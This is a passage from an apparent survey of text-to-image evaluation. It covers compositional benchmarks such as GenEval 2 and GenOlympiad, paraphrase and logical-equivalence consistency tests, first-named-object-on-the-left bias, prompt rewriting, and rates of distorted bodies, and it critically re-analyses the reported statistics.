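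The choice of judge affects the scores more than the conclusion. With the open model DeepSeek-VL-7B as judge, DALL-E 3's images passed 90% of the time for prompts with two conditions and 18% of the time for prompts with eight. By the same reasoning as before, the rate for eight should be at least 48% ($0.90^7$). In a smaller check, human raters were much more generous than GPT-4o on the longest prompts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to oversight, since raters sometimes approved an image overall and then answered "no" to one of its individual questions.

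Wu and colleagues trace the failures to the training data. They sampled 1,000 captions from LAION, of which 882 named an object. Those 882 covered an average of 2.75 of the eight kinds of concept, and none covered more than six. Only 20 contained a spatial relation. A caption that lists only five objects counts as one kind of concept, so these figures aren't comparable with the number of conditions in a prompt. The sample also can't show that training on longer captions would improve how models handle long prompts.

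### How the first GenEval saturated

*GenEval* (2023) introduced a much less demanding benchmark, with 553 short prompts that each require at most four of any object. *GenOlympiad* reports that the best models' scores rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. Much of the remaining shortfall comes from the scorer rejecting correct images.

Kamath and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human judgments of images made from expanded prompts:

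| Model | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| BAGEL, reasoning first | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 82.1 | 96.7 |

People gave Gemini the highest score, but the automatic scorer put it behind Qwen-Image, BAGEL and even Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The human scores of the last four models are too close to rank them with confidence, so near the top of the scale the automatic ranking depends largely on which model's images suit the detector. The benchmark has been close to its human ceiling since Flux.1-dev came out in August 2024.

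The scorer worked reasonably well at first, agreeing with human raters on 83% of images from older systems and on 91% of those where the raters were unanimous. But its rules suit simple, flat compositions. For example, it limits how far the boxes around two objects may overlap. A suitcase under a table lies mostly inside the table's box, so a correct picture would probably fail. The scorer also has trouble separating objects with holes from their background, so it can misjudge their colour. Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing error to changes in how generated images look, while the scorer's models stayed fixed.

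### Three to ten atoms

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of atoms from three to ten. Templates combine 40 objects, 18 attributes, nine relations and the numbers two to seven, mostly at random. This produces scenes that are unusual but not absurd, such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. Kamath and colleagues use verbs such as "chasing" only between animate things.

The human check covered half of the prompts. One person judged each image, after a pilot in which three people all agreed on 91% of 200 images. The table shows results for the original, unexpanded prompts. The expected values, which aren't in the paper, are averages of $p^n$ over the eight prompt lengths, where $p$ is the model's share of correct atoms and $n$ is the prompt length.

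| Model | Atoms right | Images expected to be fully right | Images fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 45.3% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0% | 10.9% | 15.3% |
| BAGEL, reasoning first | 71.7% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 30.5% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 35.8% | 31.0% |

Arithmetic therefore explains most of the low scores for whole images. The weaker models score above the prediction, and the two strongest score slightly below it. The published percentages are consistent with about 400 images per model, which would give Gemini's 31.0% a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The shortfall could also arise because some conditions are harder than others, since Qwen-Image got 99% of objects right but only 60% of relative positions.

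Results on the longest prompts suggest interference more strongly. Based on their average success rates, the four newer models in the table would get about 9% of ten-atom prompts fully right without interference, or 14% with expanded prompts. Kamath and colleagues report success close to zero at the highest levels of complexity. But long prompts also contain more numbers and relations, which models handle worst. A prompt can name at most three kinds of object, so reaching ten atoms requires all but one of the possible numbers, attributes and relations. If a model gets each position right 60% of the time, it will get both positions right in only 36% of prompts that contain two.

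The human labels record each atom separately, so they could be used to settle the matter. Someone could compare how often a model draws exactly three pigs when nothing else in the prompt is difficult with how often it does so when the pigs are part of a ten-atom scene. The condition is the same in both cases, so any difference would come from the rest of the prompt.

For automatic scoring, Kamath and colleagues introduced Soft-TIFA, a variant of TIFA that records the probability $P(a_i)$ the judge gives to the correct answer for each atom. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates how many atoms are right. For the image as a whole, the method uses the geometric mean:

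$$\text{score}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

This score separated correct from incorrect images slightly better than VQAScore did, reaching 94.5% against 92.4% on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. However, the average score isn't the share of fully correct images. If the judge gives nine atoms a probability of 100% and a tenth atom only 1%, the image still gets $0.01^{1/10}\approx 0.63$. The average was higher than the human figure for all eight models tested. For Gemini, it was 44.6, compared with a human figure of 31.0.

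Newer open models still have trouble with these prompts. In *EPIC*, FLUX.2-Klein-9B scores 79.06 for atoms but 34.16 for whole images. In *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026), FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512 scored at least 0.95 on only 11.6% to 18.8% of prompts before extra training.

### Few conditions, strictly applied

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) contains 801 prompts that are difficult because they require exact details. One prompt puts a compass on a boat and requires the needle to point at the setting sun. Models draw the boat and the light convincingly, but usually get the needle wrong. Another asks for exactly 37 red sweets scattered on a table, which neither GPT-Image-2 nor Seedream, ByteDance's image model, produced correctly in early trials. The prompts cover nine areas, including quantities, physical consistency, spatial reasoning and counterfactual instructions, and their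 median length is 169 words.

The language model Claude Opus 5 generated about 1,600 tasks from examples written by people. To remove easy tasks, the researchers tested candidates on five image models. They kept a task only if fewer than three models got full marks and the average score was either below 35 out of 100 or below 60 with at least one model scoring zero. Because of this filtering, the scores are a poor measure of how often models fail on everyday requests.

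The rejected examples help show what current models can do. One was a still life with eight relations, including a red cup to the left of a blue book, an orange bottle behind the book and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. GPT-Image-2 drew all eight relations correctly, while Seedream failed. If a model got each relation right 60% of the time, all eight would be right in fewer than 2% of images ($0.6^8\approx 0.017$). One success doesn't establish a rate, but Hu and colleagues list complex relations among many objects as something GPT-Image-2 is good at. The prompt is flawed because it demands exactly eight objects but names ten, so no image could satisfy all of it.

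### Grading by drawn evidence

Grading starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice, and the score is zero if any answer is wrong. For most of the hard questions, the system marks the evidence on the image, for example by drawing a box around each die or extending the line of the compass needle. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the marks fit, and the system tries again if they don't. An ordinary program then counts the boxes, adds up the dice or tests whether the needle's line crosses the outline of the sun.

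On the questions where a direct answer matched people only 68.4% of the time, the marked evidence raised agreement to 91.5%. Across all 365 questions in the human check, the system was more often too strict than too lenient, failing 13 answers that people had passed and passing four that they had failed. GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 each agreed with Gemini on 96.7% of the questions, so Gemini is unlikely to be biased toward Google's own image models.

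When the system can't mark the evidence reliably, it drops the task for that model. It does this more often for weaker models, whose images may contain objects that are hard to recognise. If many of the images from dropped tasks were wrong, the weaker models' scores are too high.

The strict score is the percentage of graded tasks where the image passes every hard question. The table shows it for the leading image models and for several systems that involve a language model.

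| System | Overall | Counterfactual | Spatial and 3D | Quantity | Latent computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 17.1 | 38.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 13.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by PromptEnhancer-32B | 15.1 | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 15.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 55.8 |
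| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing with code | 37.5 | 32.2 | 28.2 | 31.6 | 53.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 38.4 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 58.4 |

Small score differences within one area mean little. In a second run, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score hardly changed, at 14.2, but its counterfactual score fell from 23.0 to 18.4 and its latent computation score rose from 6.5 to 10.4.

Selection also complicates comparisons between models. GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 were among the five models used to remove easy tasks, so the benchmark contains few prompts that they could solve. Their scores of 10.2 and 12.4 are probably too low relative to those of GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana Pro, which were not used for filtering. This may explain some of the apparent progress from GPT-Image-2 to GPT-Image-2.5.

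The strict scores show no sign that conditions interfere with each other. Tasks have 2.2 hard questions on average, and Nano Banana Pro's relaxed score, which gives partial credit, is 40.0. If it passed each question independently 40% of the time, its strict score would be about 13 ($0.40^{2.2}\approx 0.13$), but its actual score is 23.9. However, the easy questions can bring the whole score to zero, and some tasks are harder than others. Both make the model more likely to succeed or fail on a task's hard questions together, which could hide interference.

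Both leading image models did better on counterfactual prompts than on the benchmark as a whole. The filter selected hard prompts in every area, so this doesn't mean that contradicting experience is harmless. The counterfactual prompts also often test more than a model's prior. One gives the results of two football matches and asks for the captain of the bottom team to celebrate. The model has to work out the table, match the team to its shirt colour and draw its captain celebrating as if the team had won. A failure at any of these steps could produce an ordinary-looking image, as with the implicit prompts in CF-World.

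Hu and colleagues used a language model to propose tasks and told it to consider whether each task would still be hard if the unusual rule were made normal again. If so, something other than the rule made the task hard. Publishing scores for both the normal and unusual versions would help isolate the effect of the prior, but the benchmark scores only the unusual ones.

### Planning the picture and rendering it

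When OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, so the image model could already render many of the pictures it had been getting wrong. The score rose most in latent computation, from 6.5 to 55.8. Prompts in this area leave out a result that the model needs to draw the picture. In text fidelity, where a prompt may require twelve lines that all rhyme, the score rose from 30.4 to 62.2. In both areas, a language model can work out the answer beforehand and put it in the prompt.

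PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built to improve image prompts, raised the overall score only to 15.1, so the benefit comes mainly from solving the problem rather than from adding detail. The gain is also surprisingly large, given that Hu and colleagues told their task-writing system to avoid prompts whose final picture is easy to describe in words. They did this because a language model could solve such prompts and pass on the description.

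Rewriting did not help with spatial and 3D tasks. The score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. With roughly 90 tasks per area, the drop could be due to chance. Either GPT-5.6 Sol did not work out the layout correctly, or the image model could not follow the description.

The code-drawing systems help separate these explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote web pages that draw the picture with JavaScript, so every line appears exactly where the code specifies. Astra scored 40.5, the highest of any system tested. But its lead over Nano Banana Pro reflects both better planning and exact rendering, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

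GPT-5.6 Sol allows a closer comparison because it both rewrote prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 and wrote code to produce images itself. Its code scored 37.5 overall, only 4.5 points more than the image model with the rewritten prompts. The two approaches were about equal on text, latent computation and counterfactual prompts, but code did better on spatial tasks (28.2 against 12.5) and on symbolic systems such as circuit diagrams and sheet music (42.3 against 30.4). GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently work out some layouts that were lost in the conversion to a written prompt and then to an image.

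That loss could come from the image model or from the wording, since exact coordinates are easy to write in code but awkward to describe in a sentence. The programmers also had web search, which may have helped with facts. Their simpler pictures may have been easier to grade, but they were less attractive, with an average aesthetic score of 4.61 out of 10 compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5 using the original prompts. With exact rendering, even GPT-6 Astra failed almost 60% of the tasks, and about 73% of the spatial ones, so much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to draw.

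## Experiments that change the wording and keep the meaning

GPT-Image-2.5 did better when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts in *GenOlympiad*, largely because the rewritten prompts included answers that the originals had left out. A paraphrase adds no such information. "A mouse chasing a cat" and "a cat being chased by a mouse" describe the same scene, so a model should draw it correctly as often from one prompt as from the other.

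A model can be oversensitive to wording, changing its images when the meaning stays the same, or insensitive to meaning, drawing the same images when a new word order changes who does what. Paraphrases alone can't reveal insensitivity, because a model that ignored grammar might draw a cat chasing a mouse for both "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chased by a cat" and look consistent.

### What a fair test needs

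The paraphrases should read like something a person might type, and they shouldn't add information. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025), which tests models that match captions to images, creates paraphrases with simple rules, such as putting a sentence in the passive, replacing a verb with a synonym or moving a prepositional phrase. By contrast, Lei and colleagues replaced "ice" with a description of ice, which gave the model more visual detail.

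The test also has to separate the effect of the words from that of the random seed, which can be larger. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) found, for 1,000 images, that a new seed changed the images more than a new style word did on every measure.

Suppose a tester makes one image from each of two wordings and counts a mismatch whenever their contents differ. If the wording has no effect, the expected mismatch rate is

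$$M=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of images with outcome $k$. Take a model that draws a requested cat and dog correctly 40% of the time, leaves out the dog 30% of the time, adds a second cat 20% of the time and leaves out the cat 10% of the time. Then $M=1-(0.16+0.09+0.04+0.01)=0.70$, so 70% of the pairs would differ even if the two prompts were identical.

Repeating the same prompt with new seeds measures how often the images mismatch when the wording stays the same. Only mismatches above this baseline are evidence that the wording matters. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, where ignoring the variation between repeated runs can make a prompt's effect look larger than it is.

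If a system lets users set the seed, testers can also run every wording on the same seeds and compare success rates, but they still need many seeds. With different seeds for each wording, 100 images per wording and success rates near 50%, the difference between two wordings has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Using the same seeds can reduce this margin, but only if the two wordings tend to succeed or fail on the same seeds.

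Averaging over many prompts also reduces the noise, but it can hide the effect of a paraphrase. In *VisualPrompter* (2025), average scores on more than a thousand prompts hardly changed across five seeds. A paraphrase that helps half the prompts and hurts the other half equally would also leave the average unchanged, so testers need to look at results for individual prompts.

Automatic judges can also introduce errors, because they can be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the instructions to language models that graded text changed the scores they gave, and on one task it changed the graded models' ranks in 43.3% of comparisons. A judge of images should therefore answer the same question about every image, whichever paraphrase of the prompt produced it.

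### Pairs built from the laws of logic

*MetaLogic* (Shen, Shu and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from software testing. A programmer who doesn't know the value of $\sin(x)$ can still check that a program gives the same answer for $\sin(\pi-x)$. Similarly, a tester can compare the images from two logically equivalent prompts without deciding what the correct image looks like.

Shen and colleagues generated 1,600 images from 800 pairs of prompts, which they built from a cat, a dog, a cow, an apple and a banana. An object detector, Florence-2, listed and counted the objects in each image. For prompts that gave positions, the researchers also compared where the objects were. Any difference between the two images in a pair counted as a mismatch. The mismatch rate was 59% for Flux.dev and 71% for DALL-E 3.

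| Law | A pair of prompts, simplified | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | A cat and a dog / it is not the case that there is not a cat and a dog | 52% |
| Commutative | A cat and a dog / a dog and a cat | 54% |
| De Morgan | Two ways of denying that the cat and the dog are both absent | 59% |
| Associative | Both a cat and a dog, along with an apple / a cat, along with both a dog and an apple | 73% |
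| Distributive | A cat with one of two equivalent groups / the same choice, with the cat named twice | 86% |

The rates for each law combine both models and include prompts that use "or" and prompts that specify positions. Shen and colleagues take the results as evidence that models lack robust logical reasoning. But they don't report using fixed seeds or a control with repeated prompts, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches were caused by the change in wording. The hypothetical model above would produce about as many mismatches as DALL-E 3, even though rewording has no effect on it.

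The simplest prompts, which join objects with "and" and give no positions, had a mismatch rate of only 21% on Flux.dev. A model that drew such scenes correctly in about 88% of images would reach that rate by chance. Detector errors also contribute. Shen and colleagues inspected samples of the flagged pairs and found that about 90% were real mismatches. They didn't check the unflagged pairs, and two images that both lack the same object would pass as consistent.

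The method used for DALL-E 3 adds another uncertainty. Shen and colleagues began each prompt with an instruction not to add detail, but they don't report checking whether the system followed the instruction. Fu and colleagues had resubmitted their prompts until the returned text matched the original exactly.

### Whether logical puzzles stand for ordinary rewording

Few people would type most of these prompts, and some have more than one correct image. The De Morgan prompts negate "no cat and no dog", so an image is correct if it shows a cat, a dog or both. A flawless model that produced these three options equally often would produce mismatches two-thirds of the time, more than the 59% that the tested models produced. Shen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their "or" prompts by making every option list the same objects, but their De Morgan prompts still have it.

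The double negatives have the opposite weakness. A model that ignores "not" and draws every object named in the prompt will draw a cat and a dog for both versions. Image models tend to do this. For example, Conwell and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 drew potatoes it had been told to leave out. The relatively low mismatch rate for double negatives therefore doesn't show that the models understood them.

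Prompts with "or" had a mismatch rate of 65.3%, compared with 45.8% for those with "and". (Other parts of the paper give 62% or 75% for "or".) Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to complicated grammar rather than to the logic of "or". Their longest prompts repeat the same three objects in several orders, and the resulting images sometimes contained written words from the prompt.

Such results probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary rewording. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Their answers changed most often when the rewording altered how a question framed presence or absence, and least often when it used simple synonyms. This evidence is indirect, because those models interpret images rather than generate them.

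One set of pairs may not be equivalent. The published template for numbers pairs "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog". Elsewhere, the paper gives a correct example, "two cats and a dog" and "a dog and two cats", so the template may be a misprint. If Shen and colleagues used it as printed, a model that counted correctly would produce a mismatch every time.

### The first object goes on the left

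Adding positions to the prompts raised Flux.dev's mismatch rate to an average of 63% for vertical arrangements and as much as 85% for horizontal ones. Shen and colleagues were surprised that left and right were harder than top and bottom. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Order Is Not Layout* that image models usually put the first object mentioned on the left, a bias that may explain the difference.

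They tested nine models on prompts such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing", which leave the layout open. Their score is

$$\text{Hom}=100\cdot\left|\frac{N_L-N_R}{N_L+N_R}\right|$$

where $N_L$ and $N_R$ are the numbers of images with the first-named object on the left and on the right. An even split gives 0. OpenAI's GPT-Image scored 86.4, which means that the first-named object was on the left in about 93% of its images. Google's Nano Banana scored 81.0, Midjourney v7 86.8 and FLUX-dev 88.8.

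Most of the horizontal prompts in *MetaLogic* name the object on the right first, so the word "right" favours one layout and the order of the nouns favours the opposite one. This conflict could make the layout vary from seed to seed, which would produce mismatches even when both prompts name the objects in the same order. Vertical prompts don't have this conflict. Nobody has tested this explanation on the *MetaLogic* prompts.

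Drawing the first-named item on the left is fine for "a cat and a dog", where either layout is correct. It causes errors when the scene fixes the positions, as with the 9 and the 3 on a clock face. Zhang and colleagues wrote 400 such cases and tested each with the nouns in both orders. The models placed the items correctly in 79.5% to 93.6% of usable images when the prompt named the left-hand item first, compared with 14.1% to 28.2% when it named that item second.

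If a model followed only the order of the nouns and used no information about clocks, its accuracies in the two orders would add up to 100%. Nano Banana's were 93.2% and 17.6%, which add up to 110.8%, and GPT-Image's add up to 94.8%. The high scores in the easier order therefore come almost entirely from word order. People who labelled a sample of the images marked 82.0% correct in one order and 9.2% in the other, while the automatic judge marked 85.3% and 12.5% correct on the same sample. The gap is 72.8 percentage points in both cases, so the judge did not cause it.

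The models probably learned this habit from captions. Zhang and colleagues examined 23,020 captioned LAION images in which two named objects stood clearly side by side, and the first-named object was on the left in 89.2% of them. They then trained FLUX-dev further on 2,000 caption-image pairs that included mirrored copies of images with unchanged captions, which broke the link between word order and position. Its accuracy rose from 24.7% to 49.3% in the difficult order and slightly in the easier one. This is causal evidence that training data can strengthen or weaken the habit.

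### Earlier tests of equivalent phrases

*Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues, 2022) tested equivalent phrases on much older systems. Its benchmark, VISOR, covers pairs of everyday objects in four spatial relations, with four images per prompt. The test measured how often phrases like "a cat above a dog" and "a dog below a cat" produced the same arrangement, counting only images that contained both objects. DALL-E 2 was consistent 48% of the time and CogView2 66%.

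Random variation between images could explain most of the inconsistency between rephrased prompts, though Gokhale and colleagues concluded that rephrasing can strongly affect whether the arrangement is correct. When both objects appeared, DALL-E 2 arranged them correctly only 59% of the time. At that rate, two unrelated images would both be right or both be wrong about 52% of the time ($0.59^2+0.41^2$), close to the actual 48% for rephrased prompts.

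The four images per prompt serve as an approximate control because the wording stays the same. DALL-E 2 produced at least one correct image for 73.6% of the prompts but four correct images for only 7.5%, so about two-thirds of the prompts produced both right and wrong images.

Ordinary rewording made little difference on average. After GPT-3.5 rephrased 500 prompts, the share of correct images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell from 30.5% to 30.0%. One rephrasing changed "an apple below a skateboard" to "beneath the skateboard lies an apple". Rewording could still have helped on some prompts and hurt on others.

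In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested word order by putting "cat", "pistol" and "clogs" into the template "A photo of A, B and C" in different orders. They observed that the order could affect the image. They give example images but no failure rates. The paper's better-known result, a 91.1% success rate for automatic attacks on short prompts, doesn't concern paraphrases. The attacks replaced or added words until the requested object disappeared or became unrecognisable, and many of these changes altered the prompt's meaning. For example, adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" turned the animal into sports equipment.

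### Measuring both faults at once

*Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemVarBench, a benchmark that tests for both faults. Each item has three sentences. The anchor might be "a cat chasing a mouse", the version with a changed meaning "a mouse chasing a cat", and the paraphrase "a mouse being chased by a cat". A model generates one image for each sentence.

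A vision-language judge gives a score $S(T,I)$ for how well image $I$ fits sentence $T$, with up to 0.5 for the objects and 0.5 for the relation. With $a$ for the anchor and $x$ for one of the other sentences, the difference between their images is

$$\gamma_x=|S(T_a,I_x)-S(T_a,I_a)|+|S(T_x,I_x)-S(T_x,I_a)|$$

The final score, which Zhu and colleagues call SemVarEffect, is $\kappa=\gamma_{\text{changed}}-\gamma_{\text{paraphrase}}$. Each subtraction inside the bars compares two images against the same sentence, which helps keep the judge's preference for certain wordings out of the result.

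A perfect model draws the cat as the chaser for the anchor and the paraphrase, and the mouse as the chaser for the changed version. Images with the roles swapped score 0.5, because the animals are right but the relation is wrong. This gives $\gamma_{\text{changed}}=0.5+0.5=1$, $\gamma_{\text{paraphrase}}=0$ and $\kappa=1$. A model that always draws the cat chasing the mouse gets 0 for both differences, so $\kappa=0$. Yet its three images still have a fairly high average alignment score of $(1+0.5+1)/3\approx 0.83$.

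A model that picks the chaser at random also averages zero, because its images differ as often for paraphrases as for changed meanings. The separate differences distinguish this model from one that never changes the picture. The table shows them for several of the 13 models, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Average alignment | Difference when the meaning changes | Difference under paraphrase | κ |
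|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| SDXL | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Zhu and colleagues interpret the differences under paraphrase as a sign that models respond to word order rather than meaning. But they made only one image per sentence and don't mention matching the seeds, so random variation could cause much of the difference. The final score is more trustworthy because it subtracts one part from another, which removes much of the random variation they share. Comparing two images made from the anchor sentence would have shown how much of the difference under paraphrase comes from the wording.

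### Why most of the scores are near zero

Many models scored above 0.4 on colour swaps but below 0.1 in most other categories. Ideogram 2 averaged 0.07 on relations. According to Zhu and colleagues, models can draw common relations correctly but keep drawing them when the sentence changes. Colour swaps may be easier because both versions are often equally ordinary.

The formula also makes partial success look small. Suppose both objects always appear, the judge makes no mistakes and a model draws the requested direction with probability $q$ for every sentence. Then the expected score is

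$$\kappa=q^2+(1-q)^2-2q(1-q)=(2q-1)^2$$

A score of 0.20 corresponds to $q\approx 0.72$ and a score of 0.07 to $q\approx 0.63$. A model with a low score may therefore still follow word order moderately well, though real models probably do better in the familiar direction than in the reversed one. Zhu and colleagues chose difficult items for the test set, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on everyday prompts. No newer image model appears to have a published score on the benchmark.

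Many ordinary prompts don't test word order. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) found that image models can often infer the intended scene from a prompt's words without information about their order. This works for "a dog chasing a ball", but a prompt that reverses the roles, "a ball chasing a dog", uses the same words, so the model needs their order to tell which scene is intended.

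Models can also be insensitive to the number in a prompt. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) kept the starting noise fixed and changed only the requested number of objects. For requests of between 12 and 30 objects, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did no better than chance at drawing more objects when the prompt asked for more. Its ordering score was 0.502, where 0.5 is chance, with a 90% interval of 0.461 to 0.543.

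Training a model to be more sensitive to meaning can also make it more sensitive to wording. Zhu and colleagues trained SDXL's text encoder to favour better images for prompts that compare heights. The difference when the meaning changed rose from 0.34 to 0.40, but the difference when only the wording changed rose from 0.23 to 0.53, so the final score fell from 0.10 to −0.13. This category had only about 200 candidate examples. For colour, which had about 4,400, ordinary fine-tuning of the image network raised the final score from 0.08 to 0.18 and reduced the difference when only the wording changed.

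In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained SDXL on 80 images of a cat chasing a dog and 80 of a dog chasing a cat. The model then drew a cat chasing a mouse correctly in 3 of 30 images, and a mouse chasing a cat in 3 of 30. They conclude that the main problem is understanding relations, not unbalanced data. The experiment can't establish this, because 160 images of cats and dogs don't balance the mice and cats in the original training data. But SDXL's failure on the familiar scene of a cat chasing a mouse shows that it had trouble with chasing itself, not only with reversed roles.

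### Paraphrases and reconstruction

Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026), in *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, used paraphrases to study a different problem. Image editors often run a diffusion model backwards to recover the noise behind an image, then generate the image again with a modified prompt. Zeng and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, recovered the noise and tried to recreate the same images with the same prompts. They measured the match as

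$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels. An extra 10 decibels (dB) means one-tenth of the squared error.

Zeng and colleagues wrote ten versions of each of three prompts with ChatGPT's help and used ten seeds per version. Across versions, the average for a cat on a wooden table ranged from 30.34 to 54.32 dB. The average for a squirrel on a fence ranged from 12.78 to 17.08 dB, and for the print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* from 7.70 to 12.84 dB. They conclude that wording can matter for borderline scenes, but that some scenes remain hard to reconstruct whatever the wording.

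The range for the cat may be mostly due to chance. The paper says in one place that all versions used the same ten seeds, but elsewhere it describes separately sampled noise. Results for the borderline prompts that Zeng and colleagues analysed had a standard deviation of about 23.5 dB. If the cat's results varied as much and each version had its own noise, a ten-seed average would have a standard error of about 7.4 dB. The best and worst of ten averages would then differ by about 23 dB by chance, nearly the full 24 dB observed. The worst version also described the table as "brown", so it wasn't a pure paraphrase.

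These results measure image reconstruction, not prompt alignment. A model could correctly draw a cat on a table for all ten versions and still fail to reconstruct some of the images, or it could accurately reconstruct an image with no cat.

### Commercial systems and hidden rewriting

Zhang and colleagues' image-editing test comes closest to a paraphrase test of recent commercial systems. They started with a picture of two subjects, such as a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and asked for an edit that gave each a different action. They then swapped the order of the subjects in the prompt but kept each subject's action the same.

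| System | Correct when the order matches the picture | Correct when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image | 94.4% | 79.6% |
| Nano Banana | 96.3% | 91.9% |
| Midjourney v7 | 87.3% | 82.1% |

All eight models that could edit images did worse with the reversed order. The differences are much smaller than in the clock-face test, probably because the input picture already determines where everything is. The models tested were 2025 versions, and there appears to be no controlled paraphrase test of newer systems such as GPT-Image-2.6. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) compared 12 prompts for repairing damaged photographs and repeated four of them three times under identical conditions. The repeats provide a same-prompt control, but the 12 prompts differ in their instructions as well as their wording.

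Automatic prompt rewriting makes commercial systems harder to test. A rewriter might turn "a mouse chasing a cat" and "a cat being chased by a mouse" into nearly the same detailed description. The product would then look robust even if its image model is oversensitive to wording. Or the rewriter might add a kitchen to one prompt and a garden to the other, and the images would then differ for reasons unrelated to how the image model handles paraphrases.

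Rewriting can also make the results worse. In *PromptRL* (2026), adding a prompt enhancer to the editing model FLUX.1-Kontext lowered its average score from 1.19 to 1.01 and its score for changing attributes from 1.15 to 0.48. Users who see only the final image can't tell whether the rewriter or the image model caused a mistake. If the service shows the rewritten prompts, testers can compare them before looking at the images. If it also lets them turn rewriting off, they can submit the original paraphrases and measure how the image model responds to the wording alone.

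## How often generated bodies are distorted

An image can match its prompt and still show an impossible body, such as a five-legged cat. Most counts of these errors cover human figures and rely on trained detectors or vision-language models whose results people have only partly checked.

### Kinds of distortion

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images*, sort the errors into four classes.

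| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | Extra parts, or parts in the wrong place | A sixth finger |
| Absence | Missing parts that the viewpoint doesn't explain | A hand with three fingers |
| Deformation | Parts with an impossible shape, size or proportion | One finger twice as long as the rest |
| Fusion | Parts that merge with each other, another person or an object | A hand that melts into a face |

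Impossible joints have no class of their own and fit best under deformation. Annotators who were unsure about a pose could try it themselves. If a person can take the pose, it doesn't count as a distortion, however unnatural it looks. This rule matters for unusual prompts, because an image of a contortionist with both feet behind her head may be correct.

The classes of distortion overlap. For example, two clasped hands with eleven fingers could count as proliferation or fusion. Three people annotated each of the 4,700 images in Ma and colleagues' dataset, Distortion-5K, and they did not agree on a class for about a third of the distorted regions. Totals are therefore more reliable than counts by class.

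Text-to-image models distort hands more often than faces or feet. *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators labelled 343,269 images from seven models and found visible flaws in 49% of them. Of the flawed images, 31.9% had a malformed hand, 5.0% a malformed face and 2.7% a malformed foot. Another 24.9% got a general label for several bodily errors at once. The annotators ignored anything they couldn't identify within three seconds, so these figures leave out subtle errors.

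### The Distortion-5K detector

Ma and colleagues trained a detector on 4,000 of their images and used it to check images that four models generated from 500 prompts about people. Half of the prompts came from a language model and half from real users. The models were Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux.1-dev, Recraft v3 and Hunyuan Image, all since replaced by newer ones. Ma and colleagues report distortions in nearly half of the images. Only Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced more undistorted images than distorted ones.

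The true share of distorted images could be quite different from the share the detector flagged. On the test images, the detector caught 94.5% of the distorted ones, but 17% of the images it flagged were fine. Since about 70% of the test images were distorted, these figures imply that it flagged nearly half of the undistorted ones. An expert who reviewed 50 of the new images from each model judged nearly 80% of the detector's results correct. If the detector flagged half of the images and was wrong about a fifth of them all, the true share could be from 30% (if every mistake was a false alarm) to 70% (if every mistake was a miss).

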